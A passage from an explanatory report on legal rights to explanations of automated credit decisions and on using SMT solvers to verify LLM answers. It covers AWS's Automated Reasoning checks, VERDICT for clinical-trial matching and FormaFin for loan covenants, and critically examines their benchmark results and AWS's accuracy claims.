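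In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

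Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in the Act's list of uses, such as credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in C-203/22, the Article 86 right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

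| Law | What the person can learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The specific principal reasons for a refusal of credit | In force, whatever technology the lender uses |
| Data protection law after C-203/22 (EU) | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | In force, for solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Due from August 2026, but of uncertain use until the delayed high-risk rules apply |

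The uncertainty about Article 86 comes from the 2026 amendment, which moved the main dates for the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter but relies on it to define which systems are high-risk. A bank that uses an LLM to refuse loans would be unwise to assume it has no duty under Article 86 before December 2027.

Regulation B's commentary concerns the factors actually considered, and the Court of Justice referred to the principles "actually applied". Both come close to the definition of a faithful explanation, at least for what counted against the applicant. Leonelli, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, calls rights to explanation weak because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model, but that is too sweeping for these laws.

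For the same reason, a proof that the refusal was correct may not satisfy them. Suppose the bank's policy requires refusal above a debt ratio of 40% and permits it between 35% and 40%. The LLM proposes refusing an applicant with a ratio of 37%, and a program proves from the policy and the documents that refusal is allowed. The proof is valid, but it would also hold for every other applicant in that range, including those the bank accepted. If the LLM proposed this refusal because of the applicant's postcode, a notice giving "debt ratio" as the only reason would be inaccurate, and the bank might be discriminating unlawfully without knowing it.

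Hatherley and colleagues describe a similar gap between a good justification and a real reason. A manager rejects a proposal for lack of money, which is a good justification, but the real reason is a private fear that the proposal would change the manager's own job, so finding the money would not change the decision. An applicant who pays off a debt after reading the bank's notice could be wasting their effort in the same way.

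A proof can also be too technical. If a formula is not an intelligible explanation, a file of logical statements is unlikely to be one, and the bank would have to translate it into plain language. Article 86 also requires the explanation to cover the AI system's role, which is not part of the proof. The bank would have to add whether the LLM decided, recommended or only extracted the figures, and what the officer did with its output.

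Accurate reasons for refusing a loan can expose an error that the bank's own checks missed. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of an income of $4,000 a month, the applicant can reply with a newer payslip for $4,500.

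## Checking a finished answer against written rules

If a decision rests on written rules, the bank can check the LLM's answer before anyone acts on it, rather than wait for an applicant to dispute a refusal and expose an error. The bank needs the rules and the answer in the same machine-readable form, and a program that compares them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells such a check under the name Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe how ARc works and report its test results in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. "Neurosymbolic" means the system combines neural networks, here LLMs, with formal logic.

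### What an SMT solver does

The program that compares the answer with the rules is an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.) Its user first declares variables. For the lender with the 40% debt limit, these could be *income* and *payments*, which are numbers, and *refuse*, which is either true or false. The user then writes rules that connect the variables. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for these solvers, the operator comes before the things it applies to, so the lender's rule looks like this:

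(=> (> payments (* 0.4 income)) refuse)

In words, if payments are greater than 0.4 times income, then refuse.

Suppose an applicant has an income of $4,000 and payments of $1,720, and the bank wants to know whether the rule requires a refusal. The solver adds the assumption that the bank does not refuse, then looks for values that satisfy this assumption, the rule and the two figures all at once. None exist, because the payments exceed $1,600, which is 40% of the income. The refusal must therefore follow from the rule and the figures, which logicians call entailment.

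If the file gives the income but not the payments, the solver does find suitable values, such as payments of $1,000 and no refusal. These values are a counterexample to the claim that the bank must refuse, and anyone can check them by hand. (A variant called MaxSMT looks for the best compromise when the conditions cannot all hold.)

A solver can cover an unlimited number of cases, such as every possible income, without trying each one, whereas an ordinary test covers only the cases someone ran. To do this, one part of the solver typically treats each condition as true or false and looks for combinations that satisfy the rules, while another part uses algebra to test whether any numbers fit those combinations. Some arithmetic, such as multiplying several unknown quantities together, can take so long that the solver stops without an answer.

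Solvers apply rules literally. The bank's rule states only when to refuse a loan. For an applicant with payments of $1,500, the solver would not confirm that the bank must approve the loan, because the rule doesn't stop the bank from refusing. If the bank's policy is to approve everyone within the limit, it needs a second rule requiring approval.

### From a policy document to a policy model

In its first stage, formalisation, ARc translates rules from ordinary language into logic that a computer can process. The resulting policy model contains the rules and the variables they use.

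The software splits the policy document into passages. An LLM picks out the statements in each passage that can be expressed in logic and writes variables and rules for them. If the LLM makes a syntax error, the software sends the error back for it to fix. The software then combines the results and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. It produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

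Each variable has a plain-language description, which AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. Suppose a policy counts service in months and an employee writes "I've been working here for 2 years". If the description is only "How long the employee has worked", the LLM may not convert the figure to months. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months and the example 2 years = 24 months.

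The LLM can misread the policy, so AWS provides several ways to check the model it produces before use. An automatic check flags unused variables and rules that contradict each other. Experts can read the rules in SMT-LIB, and others can read them in English. Fixed templates produce the English, so no LLM can reword the rules. However, at two minutes per rule, reading 1,467 rules would take about 49 hours, and a reader could still miss how two distant rules interact.

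AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends testing the rules first with generated scenarios. The solver produces a combination of facts that the rules permit, such as a 40-year-old receiving the senior discount, and a person decides whether it should be possible. Question-and-answer tests come next because they also show whether the software translates everyday language correctly.

A firm formalises its policy once and uses that formal version to check every answer until the policy changes. Most earlier systems translated the background rules again for each question, so nobody had a chance to correct the translation before it was used.

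### From an answer to a finding

In the second stage, an LLM translates the question and the chatbot's answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that the visitor can enter.

This translation can also be wrong. ARc therefore has several LLMs translate the same text independently (three in the published tests) and uses the solver to compare what their translations mean. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison. The solver looks for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent, even if their wording differs, as with "income is at least $4,000" and "income is not below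 $4,000".

ARc gives each pair of premises P and conclusion C a confidence score, which is the share of the translations that entail "if P, then C" without also ruling out P. If two LLMs translate an answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third translates it as "entry is allowed", the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc accepts only a reading that scores 3/3. Otherwise it reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two competing readings, with a case in which they differ.

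Some evidence suggests that agreement between translations is a useful signal. Hou and colleagues, three of whom work at AWS, found that the largest group of equivalent translations was more likely to be right than a translation picked at random, but this signal became unreliable when the translations were scattered across many groups. LLMs can also agree on a misreading. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that formalising the requirements for medical-device software repeatedly exposed ambiguities in those requirements.

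Once the LLMs' translations agree, the solver compares them with the policy model, M. In the table, ⊨ means "entails", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The loan examples assume the 40% rule and a second rule that income cannot be negative.

| Finding | Condition | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the premises contradict the policy model | "Your income is −$4,000, so we must refuse." |
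| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the conclusion must be false | "Your income is $4,000 and your payments are $1,720, so we need not refuse." |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the conclusion must be true | "Your income is $4,000 and your payments are $1,720, so we must refuse." |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | "Your income is $4,000, so we must refuse." |

ARc has to test for Impossible first, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. If the income were negative, the solver could "prove" both that the bank must refuse and that it need not.

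For the first three findings, ARc lists the rules responsible, so an auditor can repeat the proof with another program. For a Satisfiable finding, it gives one scenario in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. ARc returns no verdict on an answer that is too complex or that it cannot express in the policy's variables. It never blocks an answer, so the firm's own software has to decide what to do with each finding.

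### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission policy. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get a 40% discount, but anyone who receives a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and are sold in packs of five at $0.60 per credit. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

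A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that it is not.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | −$15.00 (40%) | −$9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Fee to pay | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | $0 | $9.00 (covers $15 of the fee) |
| Cash for the rest | $32.50 | $23.125 |
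| Tax at 10% | $3.25 | $3.2125 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the fee is higher but the total is about 6 cents under budget. No other number of credits works. Ten would bring the total to $37.54, and 20 would cover more than half of the fee.

ARc's finding is Satisfiable. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is the low season and $35.40 is available, but they don't specify how many credits the visitor buys. In the solver's counterexample, the visitor buys three packs of credits and gets in, while in its other scenario the visitor buys none and cannot get in.

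The finding is Satisfiable because the chatbot's answer is wrong only if the visitor buys credits. It would be Invalid if the visitor could get in whether or not they bought credits. Most people would still call the answer wrong, because the visitor does have a way in. A plain "yes" would also be Satisfiable. To be Valid, the answer has to include the missing condition, as in "yes, if you buy 15 credits."

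When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, both approved it. Both calculated $35.75 and dismissed the credits because a 25% discount is worse than a 40% one. These are old models, and the researchers chose the example. The example also shows why people need to read policy models. In the published output, the final-fee variable is a pre-tax amount ($38.125) in one scenario and an after-tax amount ($35.75) in the other.

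### What the benchmark measured

For a broader test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents. Many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. The researchers used 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. Most of the 186 were correct answers altered mechanically, for instance by deleting a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. Another 14 of the 186 were for questions that the documents do not answer. ARc checked all 563 items three times, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

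| | ARc found it Valid | Any other result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Answer is not correct | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

Three measures summarise these counts:

- Soundness is one minus the share of all checked answers that ARc wrongly approved: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.
- Precision is the share of approved answers that are in fact correct: 169/179 = 94.4%.
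- Recall is the share of correct answers that ARc approved: 169/1,131 = 14.9%.

Of the 179 answers that ARc approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. A reader who knows only that soundness exceeds 99% could easily expect at most one in 100 approved answers to be wrong. In logic, "soundness" has a stricter meaning, since a sound method of proof never derives a false conclusion from true premises.

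A checker that rejects every answer has 100% soundness because it never approves a wrong one, but it is useless because its recall is zero. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they also report recall. Soundness also depends on how many of the incoming answers are correct. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are correct, a checker that approves every answer has 99% soundness.

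The researchers prefer soundness to precision because their customers run chatbots with thousands of interactions a day and want to know how likely any one request is to be wrongly approved. Soundness is a reasonable measure for an operator estimating total harm, but a claims handler who sees "Valid" beside an answer needs to know the precision.

The test is also too small to show that ARc wrongly approves fewer than 1% of answers, as a claim of 99% soundness requires. All three runs used the same 563 items, and ARc made an average of 3.3 wrong approvals per run. Even three in 563 would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.4% on the rate of wrong approvals.

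### How precision changes with the chatbot

Only 67% of the answers in the benchmark were correct, and a good chatbot does much better. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers are correct and ARc performs as it did in the benchmark. Out of 10,000 answers, ARc would approve 14.9% of the 9,500 correct ones, or about 1,420. It would also approve about nine of the 500 wrong ones, since it approved 1.8% of the wrong answers in the benchmark (10 of 558). About 0.6% of the answers it approved (9 of 1,430) would be wrong.

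| Correct before the check | Approved, out of 10,000 | Wrong among the approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 840 | 90 | 10.7% |
| 67% (benchmark) | about 1,060 | 59 | 5.6% |
| 95% | about 1,430 | 9 | 0.6% |

In the last row, the check therefore cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.6%, but only for one answer in seven. People or other software must handle the remaining 8,570, of which about 8,080 were correct.

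The lender's system was right in 97% of past cases. If ARc performed as it did on the benchmark, about 0.37% of the approved answers would be wrong, just under the lender's limit of 0.4%. That margin is too small to rely on because the test included only 186 unacceptable items. The true rate at which ARc approves wrong answers could be 4% instead of 1.8%, in which case about 0.8% of the lender's approved answers would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that ARc catches a real chatbot's errors as often as it catches mechanically altered answers, which An and colleagues list as an open question.

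### LLM judges and earlier logic systems

A simpler way to check an answer is to give an LLM the policy document and ask whether the answer is correct. An and colleagues compared ARc with several versions of this "LLM judge" that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with two earlier methods that combine an LLM with a logic program.

The two forerunners, LINC and Logic-LM, both date from 2023. In LINC, an LLM translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a language for statements about all or some members of a group. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then checks whether the conclusion follows. LINC repeats the translation several times and takes a majority vote over the prover's results, whereas ARc compares the translations themselves. Logic-LM works with several kinds of logic and has the LLM correct its own translation.

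| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three LLMs must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| ARc with a single translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 118 |
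| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 33 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |

Only ARc and LINC reached the researchers' target of 99% soundness. LINC was the more cautious of the two, but it failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases, while ARc failed on five. Logic-LM failed on 1,149. The older systems' failures probably have more to do with how poorly they handle policy documents than with any flaw in their logic.

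Requiring three LLMs to agree reduced ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals by 148. Overall, it added about ten deferrals for each wrong approval it prevented.

ARc and the LLM judge that used extended reasoning are closer in performance than they appear from the soundness figures. The judge's precision was less than two percentage points below ARc's, and 179 approvals are too few to confirm that difference. The judge also recognised nearly four times as many correct answers. For the chatbot that is right 95% of the time, it would approve about 5,270 of 10,000 answers, 44 of them wrong. ARc would send about 3,840 more answers to people for review and prevent 35 wrong approvals, or one for every 110 extra reviews.

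ARc is the better choice for the lender, because a wrongful refusal costs it as much as 250 reviews. The judge would be better for a shop where each wrong answer costs only ten times as much as a review.

AWS ran the comparison and wrote the judges' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and newer models would probably make better judges. They might also make better translators for ARc, as An and colleagues point out.

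Another advantage of ARc, which these figures do not measure, is that an examiner can rerun the proof behind a Valid finding without trusting any LLM, because the finding comes with a formula and a list of rules. The examiner still has to read the formula to check that it means what the answer meant. An LLM judge's reasons are more generated text, with all the weaknesses of a model's explanations. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off between solvers, which give rigorous feedback on part of the problem, and LLM judges, which can consider the whole meaning but offer no formal guarantee.

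Other research supports the general approach. In *LogicGraph* (2026), an evaluator built on a theorem prover agreed with human experts more often than LLM judges did about whether proofs were valid, even though the judges had reference answers. The test used logic problems, which are more clearly defined than company policies.

Logic systems have also improved since LINC. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained small models to write SMT programs, run them through a solver and repair their own mistakes. On 7,254 benchmark problems, training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0%, and that model solved 91.7% of the problems in all four attempts. The paper cautions that a program can run successfully in the solver without correctly representing the problem.

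### Vetting an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy and tested the resulting model before and after people revised it, to see what human vetting adds. The 62 test cases included sentences from the policy, as well as questions and answers from an LLM and three people.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
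| Wrong answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |

Some of the revisions corrected the LLM's work. The policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but lists exceptions much later, including passengers the airline denied boarding. The LLM turned each passage into a rule without exceptions. When a test answer correctly stated that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the first rule prohibited the refund and the second required it, so ARc returned Impossible. It also listed the two rules, so the reviewers could see where to add the exception.

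Other revisions required a decision about what the airline meant. The policy offers a possible refund for departures delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. It also covers a death before the day of travel but not one on the day itself. Someone with authority over the policy has to settle these questions because a solver cannot.

Recall improved substantially, but the study is too small to establish perfect soundness. The vetted model approved none of the 18 wrong answers, but the true rate of wrongful approval could still be about 15%. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who revised the model. They had run some of the others while revising it, so the result could be better than it would be on new questions. The work took several hours for this one policy, and the vetted model still approved fewer than half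 of the correct answers.

### Sending an answer back for revision

An and colleagues respond to the objection about low recall by arguing that an answer without approval is a deferral, not a failure. The firm can pass it to an employee, or an LLM can revise it using ARc's feedback and resubmit it.

They tested revision on customer policies from six businesses, using policy models that people had vetted. ARc rated 9% of the answers Valid at first and 46% after three rounds of revision. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, because the two scenarios show the LLM which condition it left out. In the park example, the scenarios differ in the number of credits, so the LLM can add "if you buy 15 credits".

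Revision worked much better for some findings than for others:

| First finding | Became Valid within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translation | 40.0% |
| Ambiguous translation | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The hardest cases often come from a flaw in the policy model, such as a missing variable or two variables that overlap, and rewording the answer does not fix the flaw.

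The rise from 9% to 46% measures how many answers ARc approved, not how many were correct. An LLM that rewrites an answer until ARc accepts it gives ARc several chances to approve a wrong answer. On the adapted ConditionalQA set, ten rounds of revision raised ARc's approvals from 55 to 123. The published rates imply that three LLM judges rejected roughly 50 of those 123 answers. This is weak evidence against ARc, because the same judges rejected most correct answers in the main benchmark, but it is a reason to have people check a sample of revised answers.

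One comparison does favour ARc, on the 14 questions that the documents do not answer, where any approval was an error. After revision, ARc had approved one answer, the group of LLM judges had approved nine, and three other methods had approved all 14.

### Delay, cost and limits

An and colleagues report that a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because it calls three LLMs. This delay is tolerable for a loan application but awkward in a live chat, especially if the answer needs several rounds of revision.

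*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a post on AWS's blog for startups, estimates that the service itself costs $13.60 a month for 100,000 short answers. It compares this with $80,000 a month for staff who are paid $40 an hour and each review 50 answers an hour.

That comparison assumes that ARc replaces the reviewers. At the benchmark's recall, and with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, ARc would leave about 85,700 answers without approval. Staff review of these would still cost about $68,600. If revision raised approvals to 46%, that cost would fall to about $43,200. The firm would save a useful amount, but it would also have to pay to vet and update the policy.

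An and colleagues list several kinds of text that are hard to formalise without human help, including tables of numbers, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and rules that apply only for an unstated period. AWS has told financial firms that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions that need human judgement. For example, a solver could not calculate whether a customer qualifies under a rule that allows a refund "where reasonable".

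AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that the checks work only in US English and that a Valid finding covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. In its example, the checks might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

### The claim of mathematical certainty

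AWS has advertised ARc in much stronger terms than these results support. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) says the company's tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy" and "definitively verify compliance". Byron Cook, a co-author of the paper, told VentureBeat that the checks prove that a model did not hallucinate.

The solver's logic is exact, but it relies on LLMs to translate the policy and the answer, and AWS acknowledges in its documentation that the translation step "may contain errors". A Valid finding proves that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises and rules. The chatbot's answer could still be wrong if either translation is inaccurate or the facts in the premises are false.

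When the product became generally available, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Read plainly, this means that ARc recognises up to 99% of correct responses, but in the benchmark it recognised 14.9%. Its accuracy in the usual statistical sense, the share of all verdicts that are right, was 42.4%. "Up to" allows for better results on some policies, but even on the vetted airline policy its accuracy was 61.3%.

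In June 2026, Buliani and colleagues wrote that when ARc flagged an answer as Valid on the ConditionalQA data, the flag was correct in over 99% of cases. This claim about precision conflicts with the 94.4% calculated from the counts in the paper. The most likely explanation is that they confused precision with soundness. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) claimed more than 99% only for soundness. A buyer relying on the 2026 claim would expect fewer than one in 100 approvals to be wrong, but almost six in 100 were wrong on the benchmark.

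AWS made even stronger claims in December 2026, when it launched a preview of Greenlight, a separate product that checks the actions of AI agents. AWS describes automated reasoning as proving or disproving statements with 100% certainty (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). But Greenlight also drafts rules from a company's documents and translates them into logic. A proof can establish that an agent's action obeys the translated rule, but not that the translation matches what that company meant.

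No independent evaluation of ARc seems to have appeared by early December 2026. AWS has not released its adapted version of ConditionalQA, so outsiders cannot repeat the benchmark, but they can buy the product and test it on their own data. To show that ARc approves no more than 1% of its chatbot's wrong answers, a firm would need to test it on about 300 wrong answers and have none approved. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the firm would have to check about 6,000 real answers by hand to find that many wrong ones.

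## Letting a solver or fixed program make the decision

ARc leaves the decision with the LLM and tests it afterwards. A firm can instead limit the LLM to reading. In the loan example, the LLM would find the income and the debt payments in the file and enter them in a form. A short program would then divide the payments by the income, compare the result with 40% and decide. This removes the need to translate an LLM's answer into logic.

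This design also makes it easier to tell an applicant the real reason for a refusal, which a later proof does not reveal. If the program uses only income and payments, the applicant's postcode can affect the decision only by changing how the LLM reads those two figures. An officer can rule that out by checking the figures against the payslip and the list of debts.

Letting a solver or fixed program decide works when written rules settle the decision using facts that someone can look up. A loan file usually contains the figures needed to apply a lending rule. Medical records often have gaps, so a program that makes medical decisions needs a rule for missing facts.

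### Matching patients to clinical trials

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. An LLM splits the trial's entry criteria into separate conditions, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory value, and links each to its source text. It then searches the patient's record for evidence on each condition. VERDICT gives every condition one of three labels:

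- Observed: the record establishes the value.
- Imputed: the record lacks the value, but a written policy supplies a default.
- Unresolved: neither the record nor a policy supplies a value.

Suppose a diabetes trial has five criteria, and a patient's record yields the following:

| Criterion | Patient | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 75 | 62 | Observed |
| Type 2 diabetes | Yes | Observed |
| Kidney filtration rate of at least 45 | 38 | Observed |
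| Does not take insulin | Does not take it | Imputed, because the policy treats an unlisted drug as not taken |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar) of at least 7.5% | Unknown | Unresolved |

An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy all five criteria and match the four known facts. It can assign any value to HbA1c, but the filtration rate is fixed at 38, which is below the threshold of 45. No solution exists, so the patient is ineligible.

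VERDICT then uses MaxSMT to find the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The trial's criteria are hard conditions, which must hold. The four known facts are soft conditions, which the solver can drop at a penalty of one point each. It cannot keep all four, but it can meet the criteria by dropping only the filtration rate, for a minimum penalty of one. VERDICT therefore reports a filtration rate of at least 45 as the pivotal condition. It also lists the assumption it needed, an HbA1c of at least 7.5%.

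If a new test puts the filtration rate at 50, the decision changes to eligible, although nobody has measured the HbA1c. VERDICT resolves unknown facts in favour of eligibility wherever the criteria allow it, so "eligible" means that the patient qualifies if the listed assumptions are true. This is sensible for screening because a clinician can order the missing test. A lender that copied the approach would approve applicants whose files contained no list of debts. It should instead approve only if every possible value of the missing figure would allow approval, and otherwise ask for the document.

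For an eligible patient, VERDICT searches for the smallest change that would make the patient ineligible. In this example, changing any one of the five facts would do this, but the solver returns only one. Because it weights all changes equally, it might return the patient's age when a clinician would rather know about the kidney test.

### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

The pivotal flip rate measures whether a system's stated reasons control its decisions. Testers change the conditions listed as pivotal in the system's output and run each case again. The rate is the percentage of cases in which the decision reverses.

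VERDICT's reversal rate is 100% by construction when testers edit the facts in its formal representation. Systems in which an LLM decides had rates from 26.6% to 65.0%. One of these, the researchers' own LLMMatch, reversed its decision in 48.9% of cases, and asking it to list every change that would make the patient eligible raised this to only 57.7%.

The rates for the LLM systems are approximate. An LLM edited the patient records, a second LLM discarded faulty edits, and a clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the remaining edits valid. The test also covered only patients whom the systems had first found ineligible. VERDICT's 100% is a mathematical property and might not hold if testers rewrote the patient's notes, because the LLM could misread the new text.

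The researchers measured accuracy on two benchmarks of patient–trial pairs. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of "eligible" decisions that are right with the share of eligible patients the system finds.

| Benchmark | LLM used | VERDICT | Best system without a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552 pairs, from SIGIR 2016 | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
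| 363 pairs, from TREC 2021 | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

With GPT-4.1, VERDICT made the right decision in 90.2% of the 552 pairs, against 87.9% for LLMMatch, a difference of about 13 pairs. VERDICT's advantage on this benchmark was smallest with the strongest model, so it could shrink further with the best models of late 2026, which the researchers did not test. The reference answers are also imperfect, because a panel of five GPT-5 judges labelled the 552 pairs, with a clinician checking a sample, and the official labels for the 363 pairs came from a search task with looser standards. All the patient records were synthetic.

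Adding a solver does not guarantee an improvement. DLSC, an earlier method that also uses one, scored 0.700 with GPT-5-mini, below LLMMatch's 0.776. DLSC has no explicit policies for missing facts, and handling those was the hardest part of the task. Of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the reference answers on the 363 pairs, 31 came from missing information and only 10 from misread criteria.

VERDICT has a clearer advantage in consistency. The researchers gave LLM matchers the policies for missing data and even applied the relevant policy to each criterion, but the matchers' final decisions agreed with the policies in only 71% to 81% of cases. VERDICT always follows the policies if it has classified the conditions and evidence correctly.

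In a blind comparison of explanations, a clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one LLM system and in 11 of 16 against LLMMatch. The clinician preferred LLMMatch's in three cases and called the rest ties. One clinician's 32 comparisons are a small basis for a general claim, but the result fits the theory that explanations help when people can check them.

VERDICT's guarantee covers the formal version of the trial and the patient, not the source documents. If the LLM reads a filtration rate of 38 as 83, the solver will apply the rules correctly but reach the wrong decision. A clinician can find the mistake by comparing the listed value with the source text, then correct it and run the solver again.

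### Translating loan covenants once

A loan covenant is a financial condition that a company must meet throughout a loan, such as keeping its debt below a multiple of its earnings. Lenders check covenants every quarter, so it makes sense to translate each one once and reuse the translation.

In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small LLMs to write covenants as SMT formulas. A solver then checks each formula against the borrower's latest figures. Suppose a covenant limits debt to 3.0 times earnings, and a company has $290 million of debt and $100 million of earnings. Its ratio is 2.9, so it complies. It would reach the limit if its debt rose by $10 million or its earnings fell by about $3.3 million. If a missing figure leaves it unclear whether the company complies, the result is "undetermined".

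Developers usually need correct answers to train a model, but loan agreements do not come with formulas. Hall and Eiers first trained their models on 789 formulas written by a larger LLM. For the next stage, they used the limits stated in the covenants as tests. With a maximum ratio of 3.0, a correct formula must allow compliance at 2.94 and 3.0 and find a breach at 3.06. The solver runs these tests and calculates a reward:

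reward = 0.3 + 0.7 × share of tests passed

A formula that the solver cannot parse, or that uses the wrong list of inputs, scores zero. If the model writes "below 3.0" instead of "at most 3.0", the formula fails one test in three and scores about 0.77. Training makes the model more likely to write formulas that score higher than its other attempts at the same covenant. Replacing the solver with an LLM judge lowered final accuracy from 94.8% to 91.4%, apparently because the judge missed small errors in the limits.

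The benchmark has 2,527 questions about 143 covenants from 108 loan agreements. (The abstract refers to 143 agreements.) The questions ask whether the borrower complies, how far its earnings could fall and how much more it could borrow. Three trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 92.6%, 94.8% and 96.8%. The model that reached 94.8% had scored 64.8% when it answered directly without training, and the best larger open model scored 88.8%. On questions about how far earnings could fall, the trained model's score rose from 34.1% to 95.0%.

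Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much larger commercial model, got 97.0% of the questions right by answering directly. That figure is not strictly comparable, because Hall and Eiers averaged it differently and used Sonnet to help write the reference answers. Still, a bank that can send its files to such a model may gain little accuracy from the formulas. The stronger arguments for FormaFin are that a bank can keep confidential files in-house by running it on its own computers, and that an analyst can review one formula instead of a new answer every quarter.

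Hall and Eiers also propose a way to choose which formulas need review. They train two models separately and have the solver test whether the models' formulas are equivalent. The two models agreed on 132 covenants, where accuracy was 98.4%, and disagreed on 11, where it was 38.4%. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to have an analyst review the formula. Agreement is weaker evidence that a formula is correct, since 19 of the 132 formulas differed from the reference in some circumstances, mostly on dates up to the day a limit took effect.

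The benchmark probably overstates how well the method works. Hall and Eiers invented the borrowers' figures and kept only covenants that two LLMs had translated identically, which favours simple covenants. Even among these, accuracy fell to 88.8% on the 27 covenants whose limits depend on dates or conditions.

### Declining when no formula fits

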